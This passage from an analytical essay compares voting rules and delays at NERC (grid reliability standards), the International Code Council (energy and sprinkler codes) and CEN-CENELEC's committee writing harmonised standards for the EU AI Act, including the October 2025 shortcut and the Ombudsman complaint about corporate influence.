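Owners mainly objected that some existing plants could not comply. Software updates can often change an inverter's settings, but they cannot make a component withstand conditions it was not built for. The third draft let owners of existing plants claim an exemption from the voltage requirements if their hardware could not meet them, but it had no such exemption from the frequency requirements, which cover disturbances in how fast the current alternates.

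This objection was technically sound but incomplete. An owner whose old inverter cannot meet a rule must replace the equipment, shut the plant or break the rule. However, an exemption does not keep the plant connected. Manufacturers also know more than grid operators about the limits of their equipment, so it is hard to check whether a claimed limitation is real.

The board invoked Section 321 that month, and NERC held a technical conference in September. The revised draft extended the exemption to frequency for plants already in service whose owners could document a hardware limitation. NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024) records that 84% approved it in a new ballot ending on October 4, less than eight weeks after the earlier draft failed. Because approval was that high, the board did not need to use the 60% rule.

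The threat of board action probably did not produce this result alone, because voters had rejected the draft in August despite NERC's warning. But the threat was more credible once the board had acted on it. The wording also changed, and the conference let engineers explain what old equipment could do. The vote totals cannot show how much each of these mattered.

FERC (2025) approved the standard in July 2025 but ordered further work on exemptions for older equipment and their effect on reliability. In June 2026, owners were still working out how to show that their plants complied, and the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, held a meeting on the subject (agenda in ESIG, *Deep Dive NERC PRC-029 Implementation Updates*, 2026). A revised standard, PRC-029-2, passed in July 2026 with 88.12%, although NYSRC voted against it (NYSRC, *NERC Standards Balloting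 Summary*, 2026).

### Power plants in cold weather

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze equipment at power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Rotating blackouts cut off heat to millions of people, and hundreds died. The next year, NERC developed EOP-012, a standard requiring owners to prepare their plants for extreme cold.

FERC approved the first version in February 2023 because it was better than nothing, but criticised its "undefined terms, broad limitations, exceptions and exemptions, and prolonged compliance periods" and ordered NERC to revise it. CSB found the same kind of weakness in API's standards but could only recommend changes.

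The revision, EOP-012-2, failed its first ballot with more than 56% of the weighted vote against it, according to RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard*. Utility Dive reported that NERC's chair, Kenneth DeFontes, warned that the board would have "no other choice" but to use its special rule if the next ballot also failed. The draft passed in the new year, so the board did not need to use the rule.

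FERC approved EOP-012-2 in June 2024 but again ordered changes. An owner could still avoid adding protection against freezing by declaring a "Generator Cold Weather Constraint", and one of the grounds was that the protection would not be available at a reasonable cost. FERC gave NERC until March 27, 2025, to make the criteria objective and detailed and to remove phrases such as "reasonable cost" and "unreasonable cost".

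Owners have a fair argument for some limit on cost. Insulating and heating an old plant may cost more than it will earn before it closes. If the owner shuts it early, the grid has less power in the next storm. But "reasonable cost" left owners to judge what was reasonable, much as API's RP 75 let oil companies decide which risks were acceptable. A fixed formula could have protected owners from extreme costs without giving them that discretion.

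The next version, EOP-012-3, failed twice. In the ballot that closed on December 20, 2024, it got 44.54% approval, about two points more than before, according to NERC. It would also have failed under a simple majority, so NERC's two-thirds rule did not cause this defeat.

The totals also do not show whether opponents wanted a weaker standard. NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025) record that the drafting team reviewed comments from plant owners, utilities and grid operators at its January meeting. A plant owner has to pay for frost protection, but a grid operator needs the plant to run on the coldest night of the year and might reject a draft that allows too many exceptions.

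At that meeting, NERC's staff told the team that they would ask the board to use Section 321.5. The board agreed, and this time it skipped the additional ballot, which it had required for PRC-029-1. The Standards Committee then prepared a new text with help from the drafting team and NERC's staff, and took public comments until March 12, 2025. The board adopted the standard on April 4, eight days after FERC's original deadline.

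The final version left out the cost wording that FERC had rejected, but industry comments still had some effect. NAES, a company that operates power plants, reported that NERC revised the text after the comment period and that the revision included a "compliance abeyance" clause for owners who miscalculate their plant's extreme cold temperature. That temperature determines how much cold the plant must withstand. The clause affects enforcement but does not change the binding requirements.

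FERC approved EOP-012-3 in September 2025, and it took effect on October 1. FERC (2025) also ordered NERC to collect data on how owners use the remaining exceptions and on whether the definition of extreme cold is adequate. Replacing a vague exception with a list of criteria makes owners' claims easier to check, but the standard could still be weak if many plants qualify for the exception.

### Weaker, later or better

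Comparing the results with a simple majority shows when the two-thirds rule mattered.

| Draft | Ballot closed | Weighted support | Result | Result under simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC-008-2, with FERC's added requirement | December 2008 | 57.37% | Failed | Pass |
| EOP-012-2, first ballot | 2023 | Under 44% | Failed | Fail |
| TPL-008-1, first draft | May 2024 | 18.69% | Failed | Fail |
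| PRC-029-1, third draft | August 2024 | 52.89% | Failed | Pass |
| PRC-029-1, revised | October 2024 | 84% | Passed | Pass |
| TPL-008-1, fourth draft | November 2024 | 73.71% | Passed | Pass |
| EOP-012-3, last ballot | December 2024 | 44.54% | Failed | Fail |

The right-hand column assumes that drafters would have written the same text under a different voting rule, which they might not have done. Even so, it shows which drafts failed only because of the two-thirds rule. FAC-008-2 and the third draft of PRC-029-1 did, but the cold-weather drafts lacked even majority support, so NERC needed someone other than the voters to make the decision.

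The two-thirds rule weakened FAC-008, and there was no fallback to restore what it had removed. The rule also forced a change to PRC-029-1 that was partly a correction and partly a concession. If a simple majority had been enough, the third draft would have passed without a frequency exemption for old plants, and NERC would probably have had to deal with those plants later. FERC's order for more work on the exemptions suggests that the October text did not settle the matter either.

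For the cold-weather standard, the main harm was delay. FERC asked for clearer exceptions in February 2023 but did not approve a version that dealt with its remaining objections until two years and seven months later. Ballots account for only part of that time, because drafting, comment periods and FERC's own reviews also took many months. EOP-012-2 was in force during the last year, so plants still had to prepare for winter, though under a weaker rule.

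A deadline can be enough to get a standard passed without the fallback. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard, TPL-008-1, on planning the grid for extreme heat and cold. The first draft did far worse in the ballot than either of the drafts that led the board to use Section 321. But the drafting team kept revising it, and the fourth draft passed less than seven months later, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025). NERC's board papers show that NERC allowed comment periods as short as 15 days instead of 45 to save time. Shorter periods leave engineers less time to find problems like the one old inverters posed.

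In the voting model, a fallback works like the threat of regulation, with the board acting as the regulator. Some members may therefore vote against a draft because they expect the board to adopt something stricter, so a low vote does not always indicate resistance to safety.

NERC's arrangement also depends on FERC knowing what to ask for. Section 321 originally applied only to orders from FERC and other government authorities, so a blocking minority could still stop a standard that NERC's own engineers had proposed. In 2023 NERC asked FERC to approve a new Section 322, which lets the board order a standard on its own initiative, and to extend Section 321 to cover such orders. In February 2026 the board accepted proposals for a broader overhaul to speed up standards (Mitchell, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). NERC scheduled an industry ballot for October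 2026 on the revised procedures.

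## Model building codes: one organisation before and after a change of procedure

A model building code has no legal force until a government adopts it. The International Code Council (ICC), a US non-profit, writes such codes, and each state or city decides whether to adopt a new edition, amend it or keep an old one. Most states use ICC codes in some form.

The International Code Council's change to how it writes one code is close to a natural experiment. Government officials had the final vote on the 2021 edition of its International Energy Conservation Code, which sets minimum requirements for insulation, windows, heating and other features that affect energy use. For the 2024 edition, the final vote went to committees that included builders and manufacturers, and they needed a two-thirds majority. The code's legal status stayed the same, but the voters changed along with the procedure,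 so a weaker 2024 edition would not by itself show that the two-thirds rule caused it.

### Why officials lost the final vote

Few officials used to vote on the energy code. Gonchar (2021) reported in *ICC Makes Controversial Change* that a proposal typically received 200 to 300 votes in total, but that many of the main efficiency measures for the 2021 edition received more than 1,000 in favour. According to S&P Global, progressive cities and states had turned out in large numbers to make the code stricter.

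Home builders and gas utilities questioned the result and appealed against more than 20 energy-saving provisions. They succeeded against only a few, which concerned "electric-ready" wiring. An electric-ready house has circuits for electric appliances, so an owner with a gas stove or furnace can switch later without rewiring. Builders objected that such features make houses less affordable, and gas suppliers stood to lose customers.

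The board of the International Code Council (ICC) consists of 18 government code officials elected by their peers. In March 2021 it moved the final vote on the energy code to committees it appoints. The ICC reserved a third of the committee seats for government regulators (International Code Council, 2021). About three-quarters of the 207 written comments opposed the change, according to the construction magazine ENR. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) supported it.

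ICC argued that the new process would make the code easier to adopt, since some places still used the 2009 edition. Amy Boyce of the Institute for Market Transformation, which promotes efficient buildings, told Gonchar that officials would be less willing to champion a code after losing their say in it. The board also promised that each new edition would save more energy than the last, which limited how far the committees could weaken the code.

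### The two-thirds rule and a package deal

The committee for residential buildings had 48 members, 16 of them officials. Its subcommittees approved proposals by simple majority, but many then failed to win two-thirds of the vote in the full committee, as ENR's *Outrage Erupts Over Watering Down of 2024 Model Energy Code* describes. The International Code Council's *Appeals Board Report to ICC Board of Directors* (2024) counts sixteen proposals that drew at least one-third negative votes on the first ballot.

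One member then invited the whole committee to informal talks. The participants agreed on twelve of the sixteen proposals and combined them into one, REPI-033-21, which the committee passed by 38 votes to 9. Boyce, who sat on the committee, said that supporters of decarbonisation gave up some stronger efficiency measures in exchange for requirements for electric-readiness and vehicle charging.

The voting model predicts that a two-thirds rule protects existing requirements, but it leaves out trades between clauses. Members may accept a weaker clause in return for another they care about more, so they can weaken part of an existing standard under this rule even if that change would have failed on its own.

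Any of the sixteen proposals with majority support would have passed under a simple-majority rule, without concessions from its supporters. But the talks turned a deadlock into 81% support, which is what defenders of consensus hope for.

The American Gas Association complained that a "shadow committee" had negotiated the package without openness or a balance of interests (International Code Council staff analysis). People who had commented on the individual proposals did not get to comment on the combined one. The Appeals Board rejected the complaint because ICC's rules allow members to meet informally, the organiser had invited everyone, and the committee had debated the package before voting.

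### How electric-readiness became optional

Opponents filed nine appeals against the 2024 draft. The Appeals Board, which can rule only on procedure, recommended denying all nine, but the board of directors upheld five of them on March 18, 2024. The International Code Council's *ICC Board of Directors Actions Report* (2024) records a 12 to 5 vote to move the residential requirements for electric-ready, solar-ready and vehicle-charging wiring to appendices, which apply only where a state or city adopts them.

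The directors reasoned that, under the code's statement of intent, the main text could include only measures that directly affect energy conservation. This reading was defensible, since a spare circuit saves no energy by itself. But the statement provided only that the code "may" include appendices on greenhouse gases, and the Appeals Board had concluded that this did not keep such measures out of the main text. ICC's staff had also told the committee in February 2022 that it could put anything within the code's scope in the main text or an appendix.

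The decision removed one side of the committee's bargain but left the efficiency concessions in the code. Jonny Kocher of RMI, a clean energy organisation, told ENR that making a new house electric-ready costs $500 to $1,000 and that rewiring it later costs several times as much. In *2024 IECC not what we expected*, Meyers (2024), who had served on the committee, found some consolation in the appendices, which give cities carefully reviewed text to adopt.

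The change of procedure does not explain why electric-readiness failed. Under the old procedure, officials approved electric-ready wiring for the 2021 edition, and opponents had it removed on appeal then too. The successful residential appeal in 2024 came from ICC's own northeastern region, which sent town officials to argue for it. The directors denied the gas associations' appeals because the directors' earlier votes had already given the associations what they wanted. Industry's seats on the committee therefore mattered less in this case than the power of 18 government officials to overrule the committee.

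### What the two editions saved

The US Department of Energy estimates how much energy each edition saves in new homes compared with the previous one. The table's figures for the 2021 edition come from the department, and those for the 2024 edition come from *Energy Savings Analysis* (Salcido, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

| National average saving | 2021 edition, compared with 2018 | 2024 edition, compared with 2021 |
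|---|---|---|
| Energy used in the home | 9.38% | 7.80% |
| Energy use including losses in generation and delivery | 8.79% | 6.80% |
| Energy cost | 8.66% | 6.60% |

The 2024 edition still made the code stricter, but its energy cost savings were about a quarter smaller than the 2021 edition's. They were slightly below the average of 8% per edition that ICC reports for 2006 to 2021.

Salcido and colleagues found 54 changes that directly affect energy use, of which 48 should reduce it and six increase it. Some of the main changes are listed below. Climate zones run from 0 (hottest) to 8 (coldest), and a higher R-value means better insulation. Air leakage is measured in air changes per hour during a pressure test.

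| Requirement | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling insulation, zones 2–3 | R-49 | R-38 | Weaker |
| Ceiling insulation, zones 4–8 | R-60 | R-49 | Weaker |
| Air leakage, zones 3–5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Same |
| Air leakage, zones 0–2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Stricter |
| Air leakage, zones 6–8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Stricter |
| Heat loss through windows (U-factor), zones 4–5 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Stricter |
| Hot-water pipe insulation | R-3 | R-7 | Stricter |
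| Ventilation that recovers heat | Zones 7–8 | Zones 6–8 | Stricter |

The original air leakage proposal would have cut the limit to 2.0 in zones 3 to 8. The committee left it at 3.0 in zones 3 to 5, which have about two-thirds of new homes, and tightened it only in zones 6 to 8, which have less than 6%.

REPI-033-21 returned ceiling insulation requirements to their 2018 levels, which probably increased energy use only slightly. Heat loss through insulation is inversely proportional to its R-value, so going from R-49 to R-60 saves only about a fifth as much heat as going from R-19 to R-30. Another clause in the same proposal may matter more. It lets builders in zones 4 and 5 put less insulation in walls if they install a heat pump or take certain other measures. Salcido and colleagues warned that insulation can last more than 60 years and equipment wears out much sooner, so a house may use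 more energy over its lifetime even if it uses no more in the first year.

The 2024 edition also gave builders more choice. Under its standard route to compliance, they must pick at least two extra measures from a list of 53, with a combined saving of roughly 10%. NAHB welcomed the result in *The 2024 Energy Code Features More Flexibility for Builders* (2024). This flexibility need not weaken a code, because builders must reach a fixed total whichever measures they choose, whereas API's "should" clauses set no such minimum.

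Two editions are too few to show how far the change of procedure explains the smaller gain. The 2021 edition followed an exceptional turnout, so the next one might have been less ambitious even if officials had kept their vote. Each round of improvements leaves fewer cheap ones for the next. The Department of Energy also updated its model homes, fuel prices and regional weights between the two estimates, so small differences between them may not reflect changes in the code. The 2027 edition will add a third data point once the department has assessed it. The residential committee finished its part in July 2026, according to the International Code Council's *Energy Conservation Consensus Committees*.

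An efficiency rule is also an imperfect substitute for a safety rule. The owner of a draughty house pays higher bills, but nobody is likely to die or sue the builder, and no insurer has to pay for damage. The energy committee therefore lacked some of the pressures that helped to tighten the standard for dressers. Officials still vote on most of ICC's other codes, including those on fire and structural safety, so researchers could check whether those codes also changed less after 2021. They would first need a way to measure the strictness of rules on fire exits as well as energy use measures the strictness of rules on insulation.

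### Sprinklers and the price of strictness

Officials have also voted for a strict safety rule that many states refused to adopt. In 2005 ICC added a sprinkler standard for houses to its residential code as an optional appendix, according to the builders' magazine JLC. In September 2008 its voting members made sprinklers compulsory in new one- and two-family houses. Occupational Health & Safety's *Residential Fire Sprinklers Proposal Approved at ICC Hearing* (2008) reports a vote of 1,282 to 470, or 73% in favour.

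Builders blamed the result on an influx of voters. The Voice of Housing's *Fire Official Surge Sweeps Sprinkler Mandate to Victory* (2008), a home builders' account, reported that 900 fire officials arrived the day before the vote. If all of them voted yes, the remaining voters opposed the requirement by 470 to 382. About 28,000 members were eligible to vote, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Builders fight proposed home sprinkler requirement*, so around 6% took part. Fire officials know a great deal about house fires but do not have to sell or buy the houses. Even a vote restricted to officials can therefore depend on which group of officials turns up.

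NAHB argued that sprinklers could go off by accident, freeze and give a false sense of security if owners neglected them. It also alleged irregularities in the vote, but ICC's board rejected its appeal that December (Occupational Health & Safety's *ICC Board Denies Home Fire Sprinkler Appeal* (2008)). The requirement was due to take effect on January 1, 2011. Many states deleted it when they adopted the code, and some barred their cities from imposing it. California was among the few that kept it.

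In those states, the strict rule gave new houses no more protection than the old appendix had. But whether a requirement is in the main text or an appendix still matters, because it determines which side has to persuade each state to act. Opponents of sprinklers had to get states to remove the requirement from the main text, and supporters of electric-readiness now have to get states to adopt an appendix.

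A milder code can do more good than a stricter one if enough extra places adopt it. The 2021 energy code cut costs by 8.66%, and the 2024 edition cut them by 6.60%. With the smaller cut, the 2024 edition would need to reach about 31% more homes to save as much as it would have with an 8.66% cut. ICC expected its new procedure to speed up adoption, but counting the states that use the 2024 edition would not show whether it did, because politics and housing costs also affect states' decisions.

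Federal policy on the code has changed too. In December 2024, Salcido and colleagues wrote that the Department of Energy encouraged states to consider even the measures that ICC had moved to appendices. In *Energy Department Analysis Finds Proposed International Building Codes Would Cost Americans* (2026), the department instead criticised the 2024 code for adding $9.2 billion a year to construction costs. That figure uses the 2006 code as its baseline, so it includes the cost of five earlier updates.

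For 2030, ICC plans to publish two energy codes, a core version and a "Stretch" version with additional measures. It told the department that this would let each jurisdiction choose (International Code Council, 2026). ICC's *2030 IECC/IRC Chap. 11/IECC Expanded (IECCX) Scope & Intent Public Comment Responses* (2026) call for a core code at least as efficient as the 2027 edition, but do not require additional savings. Measures in the core residential code will have to pay for themselves within a period based on how long people typically own a home, about 12 years. Insulation that takes 15 years to pay for itself would presumably fail, even if it lasts for 60.

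In *The 2030 IECC*, the New Buildings Institute, a non-profit that promotes efficient buildings, objects that ICC could use the payback test to undo earlier improvements. It also criticises a cut in the minimum share of government seats, from a third to a quarter on the core committees and a fifth on the Stretch committees. Officials must persuade their own states and cities to adopt the code, and they will have fewer guaranteed votes on its contents.

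## European standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Many of these duties are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable". Companies don't have to follow technical standards for AI, but following one can give them a legal advantage in every member state.

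The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), to turn these duties into technical requirements. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has to cover ten areas listed on the Commission's website, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

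A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The presumption applies only once the Commission has approved the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for those models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers keep up to date.

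### National delegations and weighted votes

Under the CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations (2026), experts join through their national standards bodies, and working groups write the drafts. Each of the 34 member countries may send one delegation to the committee and has one vote. Groups that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment can take part but not vote. Members must make every effort to reach unanimity. If they can't, the chair judges whether there is consensus, and in case of doubt a majority of the members can send the draft forward.

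The draft then goes to a twelve-week enquiry, during which the public can comment and each country votes. The committee considers the comments and prepares a final text for an eight-week formal vote. After that vote, nobody may make technical changes except in rare cases where the published standard would otherwise be deficient.

CEN and CENELEC count votes differently, and each draft follows the rules of whichever organisation leads the work on it. Under CEN's rules, at least 55% of the countries that vote must be in favour, and those in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that vote. CENELEC requires a simple majority of countries and 71% of the weighted vote, with weights ranging from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. Abstentions don't count under either rule.

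For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC also count the votes of their 29 members from the EU, Norway and Iceland separately. If those 29 approve a draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If only the full membership approves it, the organisation's technical board discusses the matter and, if there is no agreement, the 29 decide by weighted vote. Britain and Türkiye have two of the three largest populations in CEN, but they can't block a standard written for EU law.

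The table applies CEN's rule to the 29, assuming that all of them vote.

| Countries voting no | Share of countries in favour | Share of population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 93.1% | 66.7% | Pass |
| Germany, France and Austria | 89.7% | 64.7% | Fail |
| The 13 smallest | 55.2% | 91.9% | Pass |
| The 14 smallest | 51.7% | 90.5% | Fail |

Three countries can therefore defeat a draft that the other 26 support, if their combined population is large enough. Under CENELEC's rule, at least four countries would be needed. Under ISO's one-quarter test, any eight of the 29 could defeat it, whatever their size. Compared with ISO's test, the European rule makes it easier to pass a proposal that small countries oppose and harder to pass one that large countries oppose. In the nine-member voting model, if all nine countries had the same population, CEN's rule would require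 six votes and allow a limit of up to 8, whereas ISO's rule requires seven and allows 6.

The Commission then decides whether the standard satisfies the law. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission said it would use its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. The Commission can refuse to list a standard in the Official Journal but cannot rewrite its technical content, much as FERC can send a NERC standard back but not edit it. The European Parliament or a member state can also object after the standard is listed.

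### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. *Status of JTC 21 Activities*, CEN-CENELEC's presentation on the request, noted that this left two years for work that normally takes three to five. For the first fourteen months, the committee was also writing standards for a law that was not final.

CEN and CENELEC said in April 2025 that the work would extend into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews). In June 2025, the Commission amended its request. The new deadline was August 2025 according to the European Parliament, but August 2026 according to JTC 21's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). JTC 21 missed both dates for most of the standards.

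The slides gave three reasons for the delay. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, many of the experts had never drafted a standard, and building consensus among so many interests took time. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, similarly said the Commission had asked for standards on matters that had no established practice to write down. He also listed other European standards that had run late, including one for cement whose revision had gone on for more than a decade.

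JTC 21 was also unusually large. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* described hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods and who could take part. The committee could have saved some work by adopting international texts, but it chose not to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

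The weighted vote can't have caused this delay directly, because countries had not yet voted on the drafts. JTC 21 did not expect its first mature drafts to be ready for consultation until late 2025, after the original deadline. Members spent the time drafting, a stage at which they are supposed to seek unanimity whatever the formal threshold is. They may have spent some of it on wording they thought large countries would accept, but lowering the threshold would not have produced the missing tests or more trained experts.

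CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard in July 2026, three years and two months after the request. This missed the deadline but was near the fast end of the normal range, so the original timetable explains much of the apparent failure. The remaining standards will compare less well with that range the longer they take.

### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed drafts to be published after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote.

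Several committee members protested, warning that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS. The accelerated drafts covered the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, their datasets and bias, where agreement had been difficult. Companies and consumer groups could easily disagree on these subjects, so handing them to a small group matters more than it would for a less contested subject, such as file formats.

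CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment before deciding, and every country could still comment and vote during the enquiry. The working groups would still receive each draft, but only "for information and final comments", which is a weaker role than writing it.

The Internal Regulations already allow skipping the formal vote when the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes. The October decision made this exception part of the plan. If a draft passes its enquiry and the formal vote is skipped, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published.

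Suppose a country's experts notice that a test for biased data misses a common kind of error. Under the usual procedure, they can vote yes at the enquiry, ask for a better test and review the final text before voting again. Under the shortcut, a yes vote may put the flawed test into the published standard. To get the test corrected before publication, they would need the draft to fail or the committee to hold a formal vote. A country that thinks a flawed standard is better than none will still vote yes.

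The shortcut did not change the required majority, but it gave more influence to whoever wrote the draft. Drafters had the same advantage with the generator standards. A small group will not necessarily write weak rules, and it may write precise ones more easily than a crowded committee. But members who want stricter or weaker text have fewer chances to ask for it.

### Postponed legal duties

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on July 12, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). The Commission published a reference to the standard in October, and the standard began to give companies a presumption of conformity on October 14 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). It was then the only harmonised standard for the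 Act. The others, including those on bias and datasets, were still in development a year after the decision to speed them up.

By then the EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council and the Parliament adopted in May 2026. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Omnibus cites the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Another problem was that member states had not finished setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

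The Act could have applied on schedule despite the late standards, because a company can comply without using a harmonised standard. It would have to show in some other way that its system meets each requirement, which Smith describes as more complex and costly. Companies could also have chosen very different tests, leaving new authorities to judge which were good enough. Those are sound reasons for waiting, but people who apply for jobs through a high-risk system must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections.

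Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to do so at that stage, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

NERC's board has a comparable power, and the threat of its use can make reluctant members more willing to accept a strict text. If members instead expect lawmakers to postpone the duty when they fail to agree, no rule applies for the time being, and those who dislike the duty lose nothing by waiting. There is no public evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled for this reason. But the Omnibus showed companies that lawmakers may postpone a duty when a standard is late, and that may affect how hard they try to finish the next one.

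### What the first standard regulates

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, in every sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A quality management system is the procedures a company uses to check its own work. Article 17 of the Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for designing and testing the system, managing data and risks, monitoring the system once customers are using it, and reporting serious incidents. The standard is supposed to describe good procedures for doing this.

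A standard of this kind governs how a company works, not how well its product performs, so numerical limits on errors would more naturally belong in the standards on accuracy, robustness or bias. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants under 50 and 10% of those over 50. A process rule can require the company to measure the gap, record it and have a named manager decide whether to accept it. The rule does not by itself make a gap of five percentage points too large.

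The CSB found the same vagueness in API's RP 75. Under the AI Act, however, the vagueness began with lawmakers, who required the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without saying how much risk that allowed, perhaps because no single figure would suit exam grading, medical devices and border control. If the committee doesn't set a figure either, companies will decide what is acceptable, and so will the authorities and courts when something goes wrong.

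CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines its terms carefully. It has one list of management system terms, which takes up about six pages, and a separate list of terms relating to the Act. Precise definitions stop two companies from reading the same duty in different ways, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable, just as a definition of "dust" would not have determined when grain elevator operators should sweep.

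The Commission probably made the European standard more demanding by rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. It ruled that standard unsuitable because it had a fundamentally different understanding of "risk" and a different overall objective. International management standards usually treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could manage the risk to its own objectives well by buying insurance against lawsuits, but that would not help a person its software had wrongly turned down.

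The European consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the result as a set of processes that others can verify (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)). ANEC's support is some evidence that the text is not weak, since ANEC had no commercial reason to praise a weak one. The Commission's approval is also evidence that the standard covers what Article 17 requires. Neither shows how strict the standards with measurable limits will be.

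### Corporate weight and the Ombudsman case

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

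The Commission replied that companies have expertise the committee needs and will be the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey, begun in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21's working groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness.

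The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. An independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is what the complaint was about. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how they classified themselves.

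Counting participants would not settle how much influence companies have, because countries cast the votes and a company could seek influence through several national bodies, much as a large American utility can vote in several of NERC's segments. A large company can also pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but those sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. The Commission acknowledged that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

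The Commission had a stronger argument on conflicts of interest. The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission said that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to ban such people, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation, and their rules keep working documents inside the organisations.

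The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this point in a letter of April 2026. She wrote that the public's lack of access to agendas, minutes and membership raised significant issues, because harmonised standards are part of EU law (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether the same applies to preparatory papers. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

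Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that companies dominate JTC 21.

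### Commercial conflict, delay and dilution

*Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, tests whether conflicting business interests slow a committee down. It examines the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the technical rules computers use to communicate. The IETF works by "rough consensus", which requires broad support but not unanimity. It took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a research network into a commercial one.

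Simcoe built a model in which committee members hold out for the version that benefits them most, then tested it on the IETF's records. The study used the share of participants from the private sector as a proxy for commercial conflict. It also compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards, which companies have less reason to fight over. Simcoe linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would profit from them. The comparison makes it less likely that overload alone caused the slowdown, since overload should have delayed both kinds of document.

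The IETF relied on rough consensus both before and after the internet became commercial, so its slowdown came from a change in who took part and what they stood to gain, although a different decision rule might have reduced the effect of that change. JTC 21 also has many members with money at stake, so Simcoe's explanation may account for part of its delay. It can't account for all of the delay, because JTC 21, unlike the IETF, also had to wait for legislators to finish the law it was implementing.

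Simcoe measured the time to agreement, which does not necessarily indicate how demanding the agreed text was. Companies with rival technologies may argue for years over which one becomes the standard and then adopt an excellent version, while companies that all want a lenient limit can agree on it quickly. On JTC 21, a long dispute might even mean that consumer groups and unions were resisting a weak draft.

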